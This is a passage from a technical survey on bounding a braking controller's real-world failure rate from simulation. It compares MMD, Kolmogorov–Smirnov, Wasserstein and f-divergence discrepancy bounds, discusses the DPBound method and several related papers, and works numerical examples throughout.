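MMD is popular because it has a simple formula. It starts from a kernel k(x, y), a measure of similarity between two records. The Gaussian kernel is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by a length scale σ:

k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / 2σ²)

The test functions are weighted sums of such bumps and the limits of such sums. Each has a size, called its norm, which increases with its height and its steepness, and MMD allows only functions with a norm of at most 1. The maximum over all of them can be written with averages of the kernel over pairs of runs:

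MMD² = average k(real, real′) + average k(sim, sim′) − 2 · average k(real, sim)

Since the formula gives the maximum directly, MMD needs no search for a best separator, unlike the HΔH-divergence.

F jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary of failure, but Zhu and colleagues point out that a continuous kernel produces only continuous functions, so neither F nor any multiple of it is in the class. The simplest MMD bound adds the MMD times the norm of the loss, and for F that norm is infinite. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) identifies the same problem for unbounded losses. The general bound still applies because it requires only a smooth h above F. *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (2025) highlights this feature of the result by Zhu, Diehl and colleagues because some earlier kernel methods required the loss itself to be in the class.

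For the braking controller, let the record of a run be the final gap in metres, with a gap of 0 for every collision. F is then 1 at a gap of 0 and 0 for every positive gap. A suitable h is a single bump centred on 0:

h(gap) = exp(−gap² / 2σ²)

The function h equals 1 for a collision, is positive for every other run and has a norm of 1, so the bound is p_real ≤ E_sim[h] + MMD.

With σ = 10 cm, stopping 5 cm short of the obstacle counts as 0.88 of a collision, and stopping 20 cm short counts as 0.14. The 60 simulated runs with a gap of at most 0.5 m count as at most 60 collisions. Each of the other 999,940 runs counts as less than four millionths of a collision, so together they add less than 4. E_sim[h] is therefore at most 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, before allowing for sampling error, which leaves at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ for the MMD if the bound is to meet the requirement of 10⁻⁴.

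Hardly any simulator could meet this limit. Suppose most simulated gaps follow a bell curve around 5 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, and real cars stop 1 cm closer on average. This difference would barely change the number of collisions, but it would make the MMD about 0.0019, roughly fifty times the limit. To meet the limit, the average gaps would have to agree to within 0.2 mm. An engineer also couldn't confirm such a small MMD, since an estimate from 1,000 real runs can be wrong by about 0.05.

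Changing the length scale doesn't help. With σ = 1 m, even typical runs count as small fractions of a collision, so E_sim[h] is about 1.4 × 10⁻³, fourteen times the requirement. As σ shrinks towards zero, h approaches F and E_sim[h] approaches p_sim. But if the positive gaps are spread continuously, the MMD then approaches |p_real − p_sim|, which is the quantity the engineer didn't know in the first place.

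In *Worst-Case Risk Quantification under Distributional Ambiguity*, Zhu, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2020) calculated how high a failure probability a given MMD allows. They drew ten samples from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and defined failure as a value above 2.5, which none of the samples reached. Among distributions within an MMD of 0.01 of the sample, the worst had a failure probability of 0.7%, and at an MMD of 0.1 it was 7.1%. At that rate, an MMD of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ would use up the braking controller's whole allowance. The true worst cases may be higher than these figures, because the calculation placed probability only on a finite set of points. Zhu, Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that this method never gives a value above the true worst case and approaches it as the points become denser.

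Other researchers use MMD in designing controllers. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Distributionally Robust Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Optimization with Finite-Sample Guarantee* (2022) limits the failure probability under every distribution within a chosen MMD of the data, and *Distributionally Robust Optimal and Safe Control of Stochastic Systems* (2023) applies MMD ambiguity sets to safe control. Both papers centre these sets on observed samples. The MMD radius needed to cover the real system's distribution shrinks as more samples arrive from that system, but if the samples come from a simulator, it never falls below the MMD between the simulator and the real system.

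### Comparing only the costs of runs

Vincent and colleagues avoid the smoothness problem by using test functions that jump. They reduce each run to its cost J, a single number for how badly it went, and measure the one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between simulated and real costs:

KS = max over x of [P_sim(J ≤ x) − P_real(J ≤ x)]

The one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the maximum, over all costs x, of the probability that a real run's cost exceeds x minus the probability that a simulated run's cost does. It is one-sided because only a shift towards higher costs is harmful. If a run fails whenever its cost exceeds a fixed threshold, then the difference in failure rates, p_real − p_sim, is one of the differences in this maximum, so p_real ≤ p_sim + KS. Differences in lighting or texture that don't affect the cost don't change the distance.

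Vincent and colleagues assume that KS is at most some number α and adjust the exact binomial bound accordingly. With k, n and δ as before, their robust bound is:

upper bound = max { q : P(at most k failures in n runs, given q − α) ≥ δ }

This is the ordinary upper bound on p_sim plus α. For the braking controller, α can therefore be at most 8.3 × 10⁻⁵, the same limit as for total variation.

With a cost of 1 for failure and 0 for success, only the threshold x = 0 matters, and the distance is (1 − p_sim) − (1 − p_real) = p_real − p_sim. Assuming that KS is at most α is therefore the same as assuming that p_real exceeds p_sim by at most α, as Vincent and colleagues state. The theorem correctly accounts for the sampling error of the simulation, but the user has to supply α, which is the whole bound on the gap between simulator and world. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that specifying it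 may be challenging.

The distance is more informative for costs that vary by degree. If α is 0.01 and 96% of simulated runs stay within a given cost, then at least 95% of real runs do too. Engineers can also estimate this distance from ordinary runs without waiting for a collision, but with 1,000 real runs they can determine it only to within about 0.04. That precision is enough to describe the worst 10% of runs but not the worst 0.01%.

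The same paper derives how much confidence an engineer loses by ignoring the gap. Suppose the true p_sim of the braking controller is 10⁻⁵ and p_real is 2 × 10⁻⁵. An ordinary 95% bound from a million simulated runs covers p_real only if the simulation produces at least 13 collisions, which has about a 21% chance of happening. With a billion runs, the chance of covering p_real is practically zero, because the bound is then close to p_sim rather than p_real. Vincent and colleagues observe that a more precise bound is more sensitive to a shift in the distribution.

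They tested these results in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, by misspecifying the noise in a robot's starting state. One version of the simulator provided the runs for the bound, and versions with more or less noise represented the real world. For the four-legged walker, they computed robust failure bounds with α set to 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, repeating each calculation 1,000 times. Whenever the "real" failure rate was within α of the simulated one, the bound held at least as often as the theorem requires.

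In a second test, with a running robot and a bound on a quantile of the cost, the theory was sometimes too pessimistic. Reducing the noise made the bound hold more often, but the predicted confidence still fell because the distance remained positive. The tests don't show how to find α for a real robot, and the smallest positive tolerance tested is 600 times what the braking controller allows.

### Passing a discrepancy from component to component

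Reeb and colleagues try to calculate the discrepancy instead of assuming it. Their method, DPBound, is for systems whose parts have been tested separately but have never run together, such as a driver-assistance system with sensors and controllers from different suppliers. The engineer has a simulation of each component and real measurements of its inputs and the resulting outputs. The system's final output is a performance score, and the system fails if the score exceeds a threshold.

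The method starts with an upper bound on the MMD between real and simulated inputs to the whole system, which can come from samples of real inputs. It then performs two kinds of optimisation:

1. For each component in turn, it assigns weights to the real measurements. It considers all weightings whose inputs stay within the known MMD of the simulated inputs and finds the one whose outputs differ most from the simulated outputs. The resulting MMD becomes the limit on the input to the next component.
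2. At the end of the chain, it has a limit on the MMD between real and simulated scores. It searches for the distribution of scores within that limit that puts the most probability above the failure threshold. That probability is the bound on p_real.

A small example shows how this accounts for both kinds of shift. Suppose a car's brakes fail if it overruns its rated stopping distance, and roads are either wet or dry, with 2% wet in the simulator and 10% in the world, as before. The brakes overrun on 0.5% of wet stops and 0.1% of dry stops in simulation, and on 1% and 0.1% in real tests. If the kernel is 1 for identical records and 0 for different ones, the MMD is √2 times the difference in proportions.

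| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input MMD | √2 × (10% − 2%) | 0.113 |
| Simulated overrun rate | 2% × 0.5% + 98% × 0.1% | 0.108% |
| Worst allowed mix of roads, with the real brakes | 10% × 1% + 90% × 0.1% | 0.19% |
| Output MMD | √2 × (0.19% − 0.108%) | 0.00116 |
| Highest failure rate within that MMD | 0.108% + 0.00116/√2 | 0.19% |

The bound of 0.19% equals the real failure rate. It includes the covariate shift, through the mix of roads, and the concept shift, through the measured behaviour of the real brakes. But the example assumes that the tests established the real overrun rate in every road condition.

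Proposition 1 of Reeb and colleagues requires much the same. The bound is guaranteed under three conditions:

- The measured inputs of each component include every input that occurs in use.
- If a component behaves randomly, the engineer knows the full distribution of its outputs for each measured input.
- The grid of scores in the final optimisation includes every score that occurs.

Under these conditions, the true distribution is among those that each optimisation searches over, so the maximum cannot be smaller than the true value. The argument then repeats for the next component. The simulator doesn't have to be accurate, because it serves only as a fixed point of comparison. An inaccurate simulator usually makes the bound larger, but the bound remains valid.

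Reeb and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are strong. An engineer who satisfied the first two would practically know how every component behaves, and could estimate the failure rate directly with samples of real inputs. Reeb and colleagues also outline a weaker version in which the measurements only need to become dense, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For a component with five inputs that each range from 0 to 1, a spacing of 0.1 requires about 100,000 measurements. The optimisation for each component can handle about 1,000, and the experiments used 100.

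The first kind of optimisation is also hard to solve exactly, so the paper replaces it with an easier problem whose optimal value is never smaller, which keeps the bound valid. In 87% of the 440 experimental cases, this value was provably within 1% of the exact one.

The final optimisation can underestimate the worst case. It places probability only on a finite grid, and Zhu and colleagues showed in their work on worst-case risk that such a calculation approaches the true worst case from below. Reeb and colleagues also assume that scores become steadily less likely beyond the failure threshold, and they use an estimate from the simulation to limit how abruptly the distribution can change. Both assumptions lower the bound, which may be too low if real scores violate them.

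### Eight benchmarks with a known failure rate

Reeb and colleagues tested the method on eight standard problems from reliability engineering, such as a formula for water flow through a borehole. Three had a single component and five had several. Each "real" system was a known mathematical function, and they set the threshold so that the system failed 1% of the time. They ran each problem five times for each combination of an exact or inexact simulation with correct or biased inputs, giving 40 runs for each of the four combinations.

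Two simpler methods serve as baselines for DPBound. One is the exact binomial bound from 500 simulated runs, at 95% confidence. The other trains a surrogate model of each component on the real measurements, checks how far the surrogates' final scores differ from the simulated ones, and adds a safety margin to the threshold. A bound is invalid if it is below the true failure rate of 1%.

| Simulation and inputs | Average DPBound, by problem | Invalid: DPBound | Invalid: simulation only | Invalid: surrogate |
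|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, correct | 1.1% to 36.4% | 5% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Inexact, correct | 1.8% to 35.8% | 0% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| Exact, biased | 13.4% to 92.7% | 0% | 67.5% | 70% |
| Inexact, biased | 13.5% to 93.4% | 0% | 67.5% | 75% |

The two simpler methods fail badly when the inputs are biased, because neither uses any information about the real inputs. Even at 99% confidence, the simulation-only bound was invalid in 47.5% of runs with an exact simulation and biased inputs. In several problems the average bound was 0.6%, which is what the rule of three gives for 500 runs without a failure. Reeb and colleagues deliberately chose biases that moved the scores away from the threshold, so the simulations understated the failure rate, which is the most dangerous kind of error. An arbitrary bias might do less harm.

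DPBound was valid in 158 of 160 runs. Much of this record is due to loose bounds, since a bound of 100% would have been valid in every run. Half of the 32 average bounds are above 19%, while the true rate is 1%. The most demanding test of validity was the single-component borehole with an exact simulation and correct inputs, where the bounds came closest to the true rate. They averaged 1.1%, and two of the five were too low. The results therefore support the method as a cautious procedure, but they provide little evidence that its bounds remain valid when they are tight.

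The choice of kernels is another reason for caution. A bound that satisfies Proposition 1 is valid for any length scale, so Reeb and colleagues searched for the scales that gave the smallest bounds. They did this with the exact simulation and correct inputs, then kept those scales for the other tests. For one problem with inputs between 0 and 6, they selected an input length scale of 10⁻⁸. At that scale, practically any two different inputs count as completely dissimilar, so the MMD between two samples hardly depends on which part of the range they come from. This choice is valid when the theorem's conditions hold, but with 100 measurements they don't, and minimising the bound may then lead to scales at which the method misses a real difference.

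Splitting a system into components can also loosen the bound. For the borehole formula, again with an exact simulation and correct inputs, the average bound was 1.1% as a single component and 8.9% as five. But splitting another formula, Branin, into three components lowered the bound from 20% to 17.9%.

Reeb and colleagues say that their bounds are larger than safety-relevant applications typically require. They suggest using the method as a check before expensive real-world testing, or when only one component of an existing system changes. For the braking controller, whose failure rate must be at most 0.01%, even the smallest average bound in the table is more than a hundred times too large. The benchmarks had a true failure rate of 1%, so they don't show how the bound would behave for a much safer system.

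### Feedback loops

The method requires components in a fixed order, with signals that only move forward. The braking controller doesn't fit, because its braking changes the distance the sensors measure at the next step. An engineer could treat the 300 control steps as a chain of 300 copies of the system, but each copy would add its own worst case to the discrepancy. Reeb and colleagues leave systems with feedback to future research.

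The closest later work appears to be *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which covers components in series and in feedback loops. It uses sets of possible outputs instead of probability distributions. A model conforms to a component if the set of outputs it can produce includes every output of the component. The paper proves that a system of conforming models also conforms, assuming that feedback in loops takes effect only after a delay. If the output set of a conforming model of the braking controller contained no collisions, the real system could not collide either, but if it contained any, the result would not show how often collisions occur.

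## Wasserstein distance and safety margins

A simulated car that stops 30 cm short of an obstacle comes closer to failing than one that stops 5 m short. Total variation does not reflect this, because it treats any two different records as equally far apart. The Wasserstein distance takes into account how far apart they are. For the braking controller, the record of a run is again its final gap in metres, and every collision is recorded as a gap of 0.

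### Distance as movement of probability

Suppose an engineer pairs simulated runs with real ones so that the pairs use up both distributions exactly. Each pair has a distance, which is the difference between its two gaps. The Wasserstein distance W₁ is the smallest average distance that any pairing can achieve:

W₁ = min over pairings of the average of |real gap − simulated gap|

Equivalently, W₁ is the least average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every real car stops 1 cm closer to the obstacle than its simulated counterpart, W₁ is 1 cm. It is also 1 cm if one real car in 500 stops 5 m closer and the others stop exactly where the simulated ones do.

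As an integral probability metric, W₁ has this form:

W₁ = max over g with slope at most 1 of E_real[g] − E_sim[g]

One half of this equality is easy to prove. If g has a slope of at most 1, its values for two paired runs differ by at most the distance between them. Its averages over the simulated and real runs therefore differ by at most the average distance between paired runs, whichever pairing the engineer chooses. Kantorovich and Rubinstein proved the harder half, that some function reaches W₁ exactly. For example, when every real car stops 1 cm closer than in simulation, the function "minus the gap" reaches W₁. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (Fan, Park and Xu, 2023) calls W₁ the Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance for this reason.

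By the usual Wasserstein bound, if a loss changes by at most L per metre, its real-world average is at most its simulated average plus L · W₁.

This bound fails for a loss that is either 0 or 1, because no finite L is large enough. A car that stops 1 mm short of an obstacle has a loss of 0 and a car that touches it has a loss of 1, so the slope between them is 1,000 per metre. If the gap is a thousandth of a millimetre, the slope is a million per metre, and it grows without limit as the gap shrinks. If every simulated car stops 1 mm short and every real car travels 1 mm further, W₁ is only 1 mm, but p_sim is 0 and p_real is 1.

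### The margin bound

In that example, every simulated car came within 1 mm of failing. A bound can take account of this by counting near misses as well as failures. Let s be a safety margin in metres, and take the pairing with the smallest average distance. If a real run ends in a collision, one of two things is true of its simulated partner:

- The partner's gap was at most s.
- The partner's gap was more than s, so the two runs are more than s apart.

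The real failure rate is therefore at most the probability of a simulated gap of s or less, plus the fraction of pairs that are more than s apart. If that fraction is ρ, those pairs alone contribute at least ρ · s to the average distance, so ρ is at most W₁/s. This gives the margin bound:

p_real ≤ P_sim(gap at most s) + W₁/s

The bound holds for every s, so the engineer can choose the one that makes it tightest. A wider margin makes the first term larger and the second smaller.

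The general IPM bound gives a slightly better version if the function that bounds the failure indicator from above is h(gap) = 1 − gap/s, cut off at zero. Its slope is at most 1/s in magnitude, so p_real ≤ E_sim[h] + W₁/s. With a margin s of 50 cm, a simulated car that stops 30 cm short counts as 0.4 of a collision instead of a whole one.

### How the worst case uses near misses

With the best choice of s, no further improvement is possible without more information. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, prove that the smallest value of E_sim[h] + W₁/s equals the highest failure rate of any distribution within that Wasserstein distance of the simulator. They also show what this worst case looks like. It is the simulated probability of an enlarged failure set:

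worst-case p_real = P_sim(gap at most s*)

The distance s* depends on the allowed value of W₁. The worst distribution turns every run with a gap of at most s* into a collision and leaves the others unchanged, and s* is the distance at which these moves use up the whole allowance. (The formula assumes that no lump of probability lies at exactly s*.)

Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, describe the allowance as a transport budget and restate the result for a finite set of runs. For N simulated runs, the budget is N · W₁ metres in total. The worst case spends it greedily:

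1. Runs that have already failed cost nothing.
2. The run with the smallest gap becomes a collision at a cost equal to that gap, then the run with the next smallest gap, and so on.
3. When the budget no longer covers the next run, a matching fraction of that run's probability moves.

The braking controller is allowed 100 collisions in a million runs. The simulator already produces 10, so 90 near misses would have to become collisions to reach the limit. The simulated runs include 50 with gaps between 0 and 0.5 m, or about 100 per metre. If that density holds up to 0.9 m, the 90 nearest misses lie within that distance and their gaps total about 40 m, an average of 0.04 mm per run over the million runs. *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* gives the general test, which the 2022 paper states as a sum. The smallest distances to failure for the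 permitted fraction of runs, added up and divided by N, must exceed the allowed W₁. The braking controller passes only if W₁ is below 0.04 mm, even before allowing for sampling error.

Blanchet and Murthy also give an example in which a Wasserstein worst case is far better than trusting the model. An insurer starts with some capital, collects premiums and pays claims of random size, and it fails if its reserves run out within a fixed period. The baseline model is Brownian motion, a standard approximation that makes large losses much too rare. With a starting capital of 250 units, the baseline's ruin probability was about a trillionth of an accurate estimate. They chose the size of the ambiguity set from a sample of claims, and the resulting worst case was about 11 times too high. Allowing for uncertainty about the model raised the baseline's ruin probability as much as cutting the starting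 capital from 250 units to 74 would have.

For starting capitals from 50 to 250 units, the worst case was 11 to 15 times too high. This is a good result for a model that can be wrong by a factor of a trillion, but it relied on actual claims and on knowing how claims add up to a loss. An 11-fold overestimate would also turn a true collision rate of 10⁻⁵ into 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, just above the braking controller's limit.

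### An average error of 10 cm and a largest error of 50 cm

Suppose the engineer knows that real and simulated gaps differ by 0.1 m on average, under the best pairing. Such a simulator would be impressively accurate, but the second term of the margin bound is then 0.1/s, which falls to 10⁻⁴ only at a margin of 1,000 m. Every simulated car stops within 1,000 m of the obstacle, so the first term is 1 at that margin and the bound is vacuous.

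A smaller margin gives an informative bound, but one still far above the required failure rate. Suppose, as before, that most simulated gaps follow a bell curve around 5 m with a standard deviation of 1 m. A margin of about 2.5 m then gives the lowest bound, 4.6%. A budget of 100,000 m for a million runs is enough to turn every run with a gap below about 3.2 m into a collision, so the exact worst case is 3.6%, which is 360 times the required failure rate.

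Now suppose the engineer knows instead that no run differs by more than 0.5 m. More precisely, some pairing exists in which no two partners are more than 0.5 m apart. At a margin of 0.5 m, the second term of the bound disappears:

p_real ≤ P_sim(gap at most 0.5 m)

The simulator produced 60 such runs in a million. The exact binomial upper bound on their rate is about 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence, so the controller meets the requirement.

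The second engineer's simulator could be much worse on average, since every real car might stop 0.5 m closer than its simulated partner. A limit on the largest error still helps more, because most cars have several metres to spare and would not collide with an error of 0.5 m, whereas a limit on the average allows the whole error to fall on a few runs. Ignoring sampling error, the braking controller can tolerate a largest error of 0.9 m but an average error of only 0.04 mm. In the worst case under either limit, the 90 nearest misses become collisions.

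Distances of higher order lie between these two extremes. Fan and colleagues define the distance of order p, W_p, by averaging the p-th power of the distance between partners and taking the p-th root. The second term of the margin bound becomes (W_p/s)^p. With a margin of 0.5 m and an order of 7, a W₇ of 0.1 m would be small enough, since the total is about 8.7 × 10⁻⁵. But a single error of 5 m in 780 billion runs would make W₇ equal to 0.1 m, so this condition is almost as strict as a limit on every run.

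### Allowing for exceptions

A limit on every run is hard to defend if a brake line can burst. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, study a weaker condition, in which all but a fraction ρ of the probability moves by at most s and the rest can move anywhere. They prove that the worst case then has a simple form. For the braking controller it is:

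p_real ≤ P_sim(gap at most s) + ρ

This is the total variation bound when s = 0 and the bound for a largest error when ρ = 0. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the same condition to safe planning for robots.

At a margin of 0.5 m, the first term is 7.4 × 10⁻⁵, which leaves 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ for exceptions, or about one run in 38,000. The table compares how useful each kind of knowledge is.

| What the engineer knows about real and simulated gaps | Bound on p_real | Meets 10⁻⁴? |
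|---|---|---|
| They differ by 0.1 m on average | 3.6 × 10⁻² | No |
| They never differ by more than 0.5 m | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| They differ by more than 0.5 m in at most one run in 38,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Just |

### What could justify a limit on the largest error

Showing by testing alone that the simulated and real gaps agree to within 0.5 m would take many runs. The engineer could repeat each real run in the simulator and compare the gaps. By the rule of three, it takes about 115,000 pairs without an exception to show that exceptions occur in at most one run in 38,000. That is nearly four times the number of collision-free real runs needed to establish the required failure rate directly.

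Comparing the two distributions instead of matched runs doesn't solve the problem. When each record is a single number, the largest displacement is the largest difference between corresponding quantiles of the two distributions. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. An engineer can estimate it by sorting the simulated and real gaps and comparing the smallest with the smallest, the median with the median, and so on. But the near misses that matter make up fewer than one run in 10,000, so a sample of 1,000 real runs may contain none.

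Long and colleagues give a formula for how far a sample of n real gaps can lie from the distribution that produced it. It requires the gaps to fall within a limited range and to have a probability density of at least c everywhere in that range. With an accepted chance δ of being wrong, the largest displacement is then at most:

(1/c) · √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

In the braking simulator, the density of gaps just above zero is about 100 per metre in a million runs, or 10⁻⁴ per metre. If the real density is similar, 1,000 real runs limit the displacement to about 430 m. Lowering that limit to 0.5 m would take roughly 740 million runs. A safe car should have few near misses, but this makes c small and the formula useless. Long and colleagues add that c is usually unknown, so users tune the limit in practice and lose the guarantee.

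Knowledge of the mechanism is a more promising source of such a limit. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that if an outcome changes by at most k for each unit of change in the underlying quantities, a limit on the error in those quantities gives a limit k times as large on the error in the outcome. At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 m in a second, so each hundredth of a second of unmodelled delay adds up to 14 cm of error in the stopping distance. A delay of 0.036 seconds is enough to reach the 0.5 m limit. The earlier simulator, whose brakes respond a tenth of a second too early, would exceed it by a wide margin. On a 14 m stop, an error of about 3.5% in the car's deceleration would also reach the limit.

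An engineer could derive such limits from manufacturing tolerances, physical laws and tests of individual parts, and treat conditions outside those limits, such as ice or burst brake lines, as exceptions. The engineer would then need separate evidence that those exceptions are rare enough. They would also have to account for all the remaining errors together, since a small delay and slightly weak brakes can occur in the same run.

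Published bounds on simulator error often apply to an average instead. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) bounds the mean error of a mathematical model over one time step, using a detailed simulator in place of the real world. *SPiDR* (2025) bounds the W₁ distance between simulated and real dynamics at each step. Neither bounds the error of every complete run. The difference matters in practice. In tests by Sangeerth and colleagues, a wheeled robot collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs when its controller relied on an earlier error function that ignored randomness.

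### A bound with separate terms for inputs and labels

Chen and Xia also use optimal pairings, but they pair inputs and account for labels separately. They define covariate shift as:

S_cov = min over pairings of [average distance between paired inputs + β · H]

H is the relative entropy between the chosen pairing and a random pairing of source and target inputs, so it is zero when the chosen pairing is random and grows as the pairing becomes more selective. With a small positive β, the best pairing still matches mostly nearby inputs, but it is unique and gives some weight to every combination. Without the entropy term, S_cov would be the ordinary W₁ distance between the inputs.

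The concept shift, S_cpt, uses the same pairing. For each pair, it takes the W₁ distance between the distribution of labels at the source input and the distribution of labels at the target input, and then averages over all pairs. The bound for a model h is:

err_real(h) ≤ err_sim(h) + L_h · L′ · S_cov + L · S_cpt

L_h is the largest slope of the model, L limits how fast the loss changes with the correct label, and L′ limits how fast it changes with the prediction. For each pair in the proof, moving from the simulated input to its real partner changes the prediction by at most L_h times the distance between them, which changes the loss by at most L′L_h times that distance. The change of label adds at most L times the distance between the labels. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound.

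Chen and Xia estimate the concept shift from labelled examples in both settings. They find the best pairing between two samples of inputs and average the distances between the paired inputs' observed labels. This average tends to be too high if the same input can have different labels, because two labels can differ by chance even when their distributions are the same.

Chen and Xia tested the bound on predictions of the temperature at which mutated enzymes change state. They trained a small neural network on the largest of 180 enzyme families and used the other 179 as targets, with absolute error as the loss. In their scatter plot, the test errors generally lie just below the estimated bounds. These bounds are much tighter than most of their kind, but the target labels used to estimate each one would also have given the test error directly. The experiment therefore shows that the two shift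 terms can explain a loss of accuracy, but not that they can replace target labels.

### Whether the slope condition can hold for failures

For a perception network, the zero-one loss satisfies the condition with L = L′ = 1 if two different labels are a distance of 1 apart. But a classifier's answer jumps from "no pedestrian" to "pedestrian" between two almost identical images, so the network's slope, L_h, is infinite unless a gap separates the two kinds of input.

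A network that outputs a probability can have a finite slope, so the engineer can bound its average absolute error instead. If the network answers "pedestrian" whenever the probability is above 0.5, every wrong answer has an error of at least 0.5, so the rate of wrong answers is at most twice the average error. This bound is valid, but it would still be 2% for a network that is always right with 99% confidence.

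For whole runs, the condition can hold in a way that makes the bound nearly useless. The rule that predicts a safe stop from any starting conditions has an error rate equal to the failure rate. Its slope is zero because its prediction never changes, so the covariate term disappears, leaving p_real ≤ p_sim + S_cpt. The concept shift S_cpt is now the average difference in collision probability between paired simulated and real starts, which can't be smaller than the difference between p_real and p_sim.

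Estimating this term for the braking controller gives a misleadingly good result. None of the 1,000 real runs ended in a collision, so the real and simulated labels differ only because of the 10 simulated collisions. The estimate of S_cpt is therefore 10⁻⁵ however the runs are paired, and the estimated bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵. This is well within the requirement but does not account for sampling error. If the true p_real were 10⁻³, ten times the limit, 1,000 real runs would still have a 37% chance of producing no collisions, and so the same estimated bound.

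## Ambiguity sets based on likelihood ratios

Likelihood-ratio bounds limit how much more likely an outcome can be in the real world than in the simulator, whereas Wasserstein bounds limit how far outcomes can move between the two. The worst case under a likelihood-ratio limit makes the collisions that already happen in the simulator more frequent. Near misses do not affect this worst case, but a Wasserstein limit allows them to become collisions.

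Both kinds of bound use an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution within a stated discrepancy (the radius) of the simulator's. The bound is the highest failure rate of any distribution in the set, and it is valid if the set contains the real distribution.

### Measures built from the density ratio

Let w be the probability density of a complete run, including its outcome, in the real world divided by its density in the simulator. If the simulator can produce every run that occurs in the real world, w averages 1 over simulated runs. An f-divergence measures how much w differs from 1 by averaging f(w) over simulated runs, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0.

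| Discrepancy | Definition, with averages over simulated runs |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance | ½ · average of \|w − 1\| |
| Hellinger distance | square root of ½ · average of (√w − 1)² |
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence | average of w · ln w |
| Chi-squared divergence | average of (w − 1)² |
| Capped density ratio | largest value of w |

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. In the order used here, it equals the average of ln w over real runs. Some researchers halve the chi-squared divergence, so the same radius can define different ambiguity sets in different papers.

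If w is capped at 3, the worst distribution draws only from the worst third of simulated runs, so the worst-case expected loss is the average loss over that third. The average over a worst fraction like this is called the conditional value at risk. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) lists it, along with KL and chi-squared, as a special case of f-divergence sets.

### Reducing the problem to two coins

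A run contains thousands of measurements, but the worst-case failure rate depends only on how often runs fail. Write p for p_sim and q for p_real. Among simulated failures, the average of w is q/p, and among safe runs it is (1 − q)/(1 − p). Replacing each run's ratio by the average for its group can only lower the average of f(w), because f is convex. This is a case of the data-processing inequality: discarding information never increases an f-divergence. So for any real distribution within radius ρ:

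p · f(q/p) + (1 − p) · f((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ρ

The left side is the divergence between two biased coins, one that shows "failure" with probability q and one with probability p. The worst-case failure rate is the largest q that satisfies the inequality. Some distribution in the set always reaches this rate. It makes every simulated failure q/p times as likely and scales down the probabilities of all safe runs equally. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses the same reduction to find worst-case quantiles.

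Each discrepancy then gives its own bound:

- **Total variation:** q = p + ρ.
- **Chi-squared:** the inequality becomes (q − p)² / (p(1 − p)) ≤ ρ, so q = p + √(ρp(1 − p)).
- **KL:** q is the largest solution of q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ρ. It has no closed form, but a computer finds it instantly by bisection.
- **Hellinger:** the condition is √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) ≥ 1 − ρ². Setting p = sin²a and q = sin²b turns the left side into cos(b − a), so q = sin²(arcsin √p + arccos(1 − ρ²)), until q reaches 1.
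- **Ratio of at most B:** q = B · p, or 1 if that is smaller.

All five bounds increase with p, so an engineer can use the 95% upper bound on p_sim as p. For the braking controller, this is 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. The table also shows the bound for a controller that is a hundred times safer in simulation, and the largest radius (rounded down) at which the original controller still meets its requirement of 10⁻⁴.

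| Discrepancy | Example radius | Bound for p = 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | Bound for p = 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | Largest radius that certifies 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hellinger | 0.05 | 5.6 × 10⁻³ | 5.1 × 10⁻³ | 0.0041 |
| KL | 0.01 | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Chi-squared | 0.01 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Density ratio | 3 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.8 |

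The radii are on different scales, so a KL divergence of 0.01 is not the same mismatch as a total variation of 0.01. With the halved definition of chi-squared, the bound at a radius of 0.01 would be 6.0 × 10⁻⁴.

### Rare failures and the cap on the ratio

The column for the safer controller shows how each bound behaves when failures are rare. A hundredfold cut in the simulated failure rate has almost no effect on the total variation and Hellinger bounds, because the radius alone accounts for most of each. It halves the KL bound, divides the chi-squared bound by about ten, and divides the capped-ratio bound by the full hundred.

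KL and chi-squared divergences are averages over all runs, so the worst-case distribution can differ from the simulated one almost entirely in the few runs that fail. At a KL divergence of 0.01, collisions can be 147 times as likely as in simulation while the likelihood ratio for safe runs stays close to 1. A cap on the likelihood ratio prevents this because it applies to every run separately.

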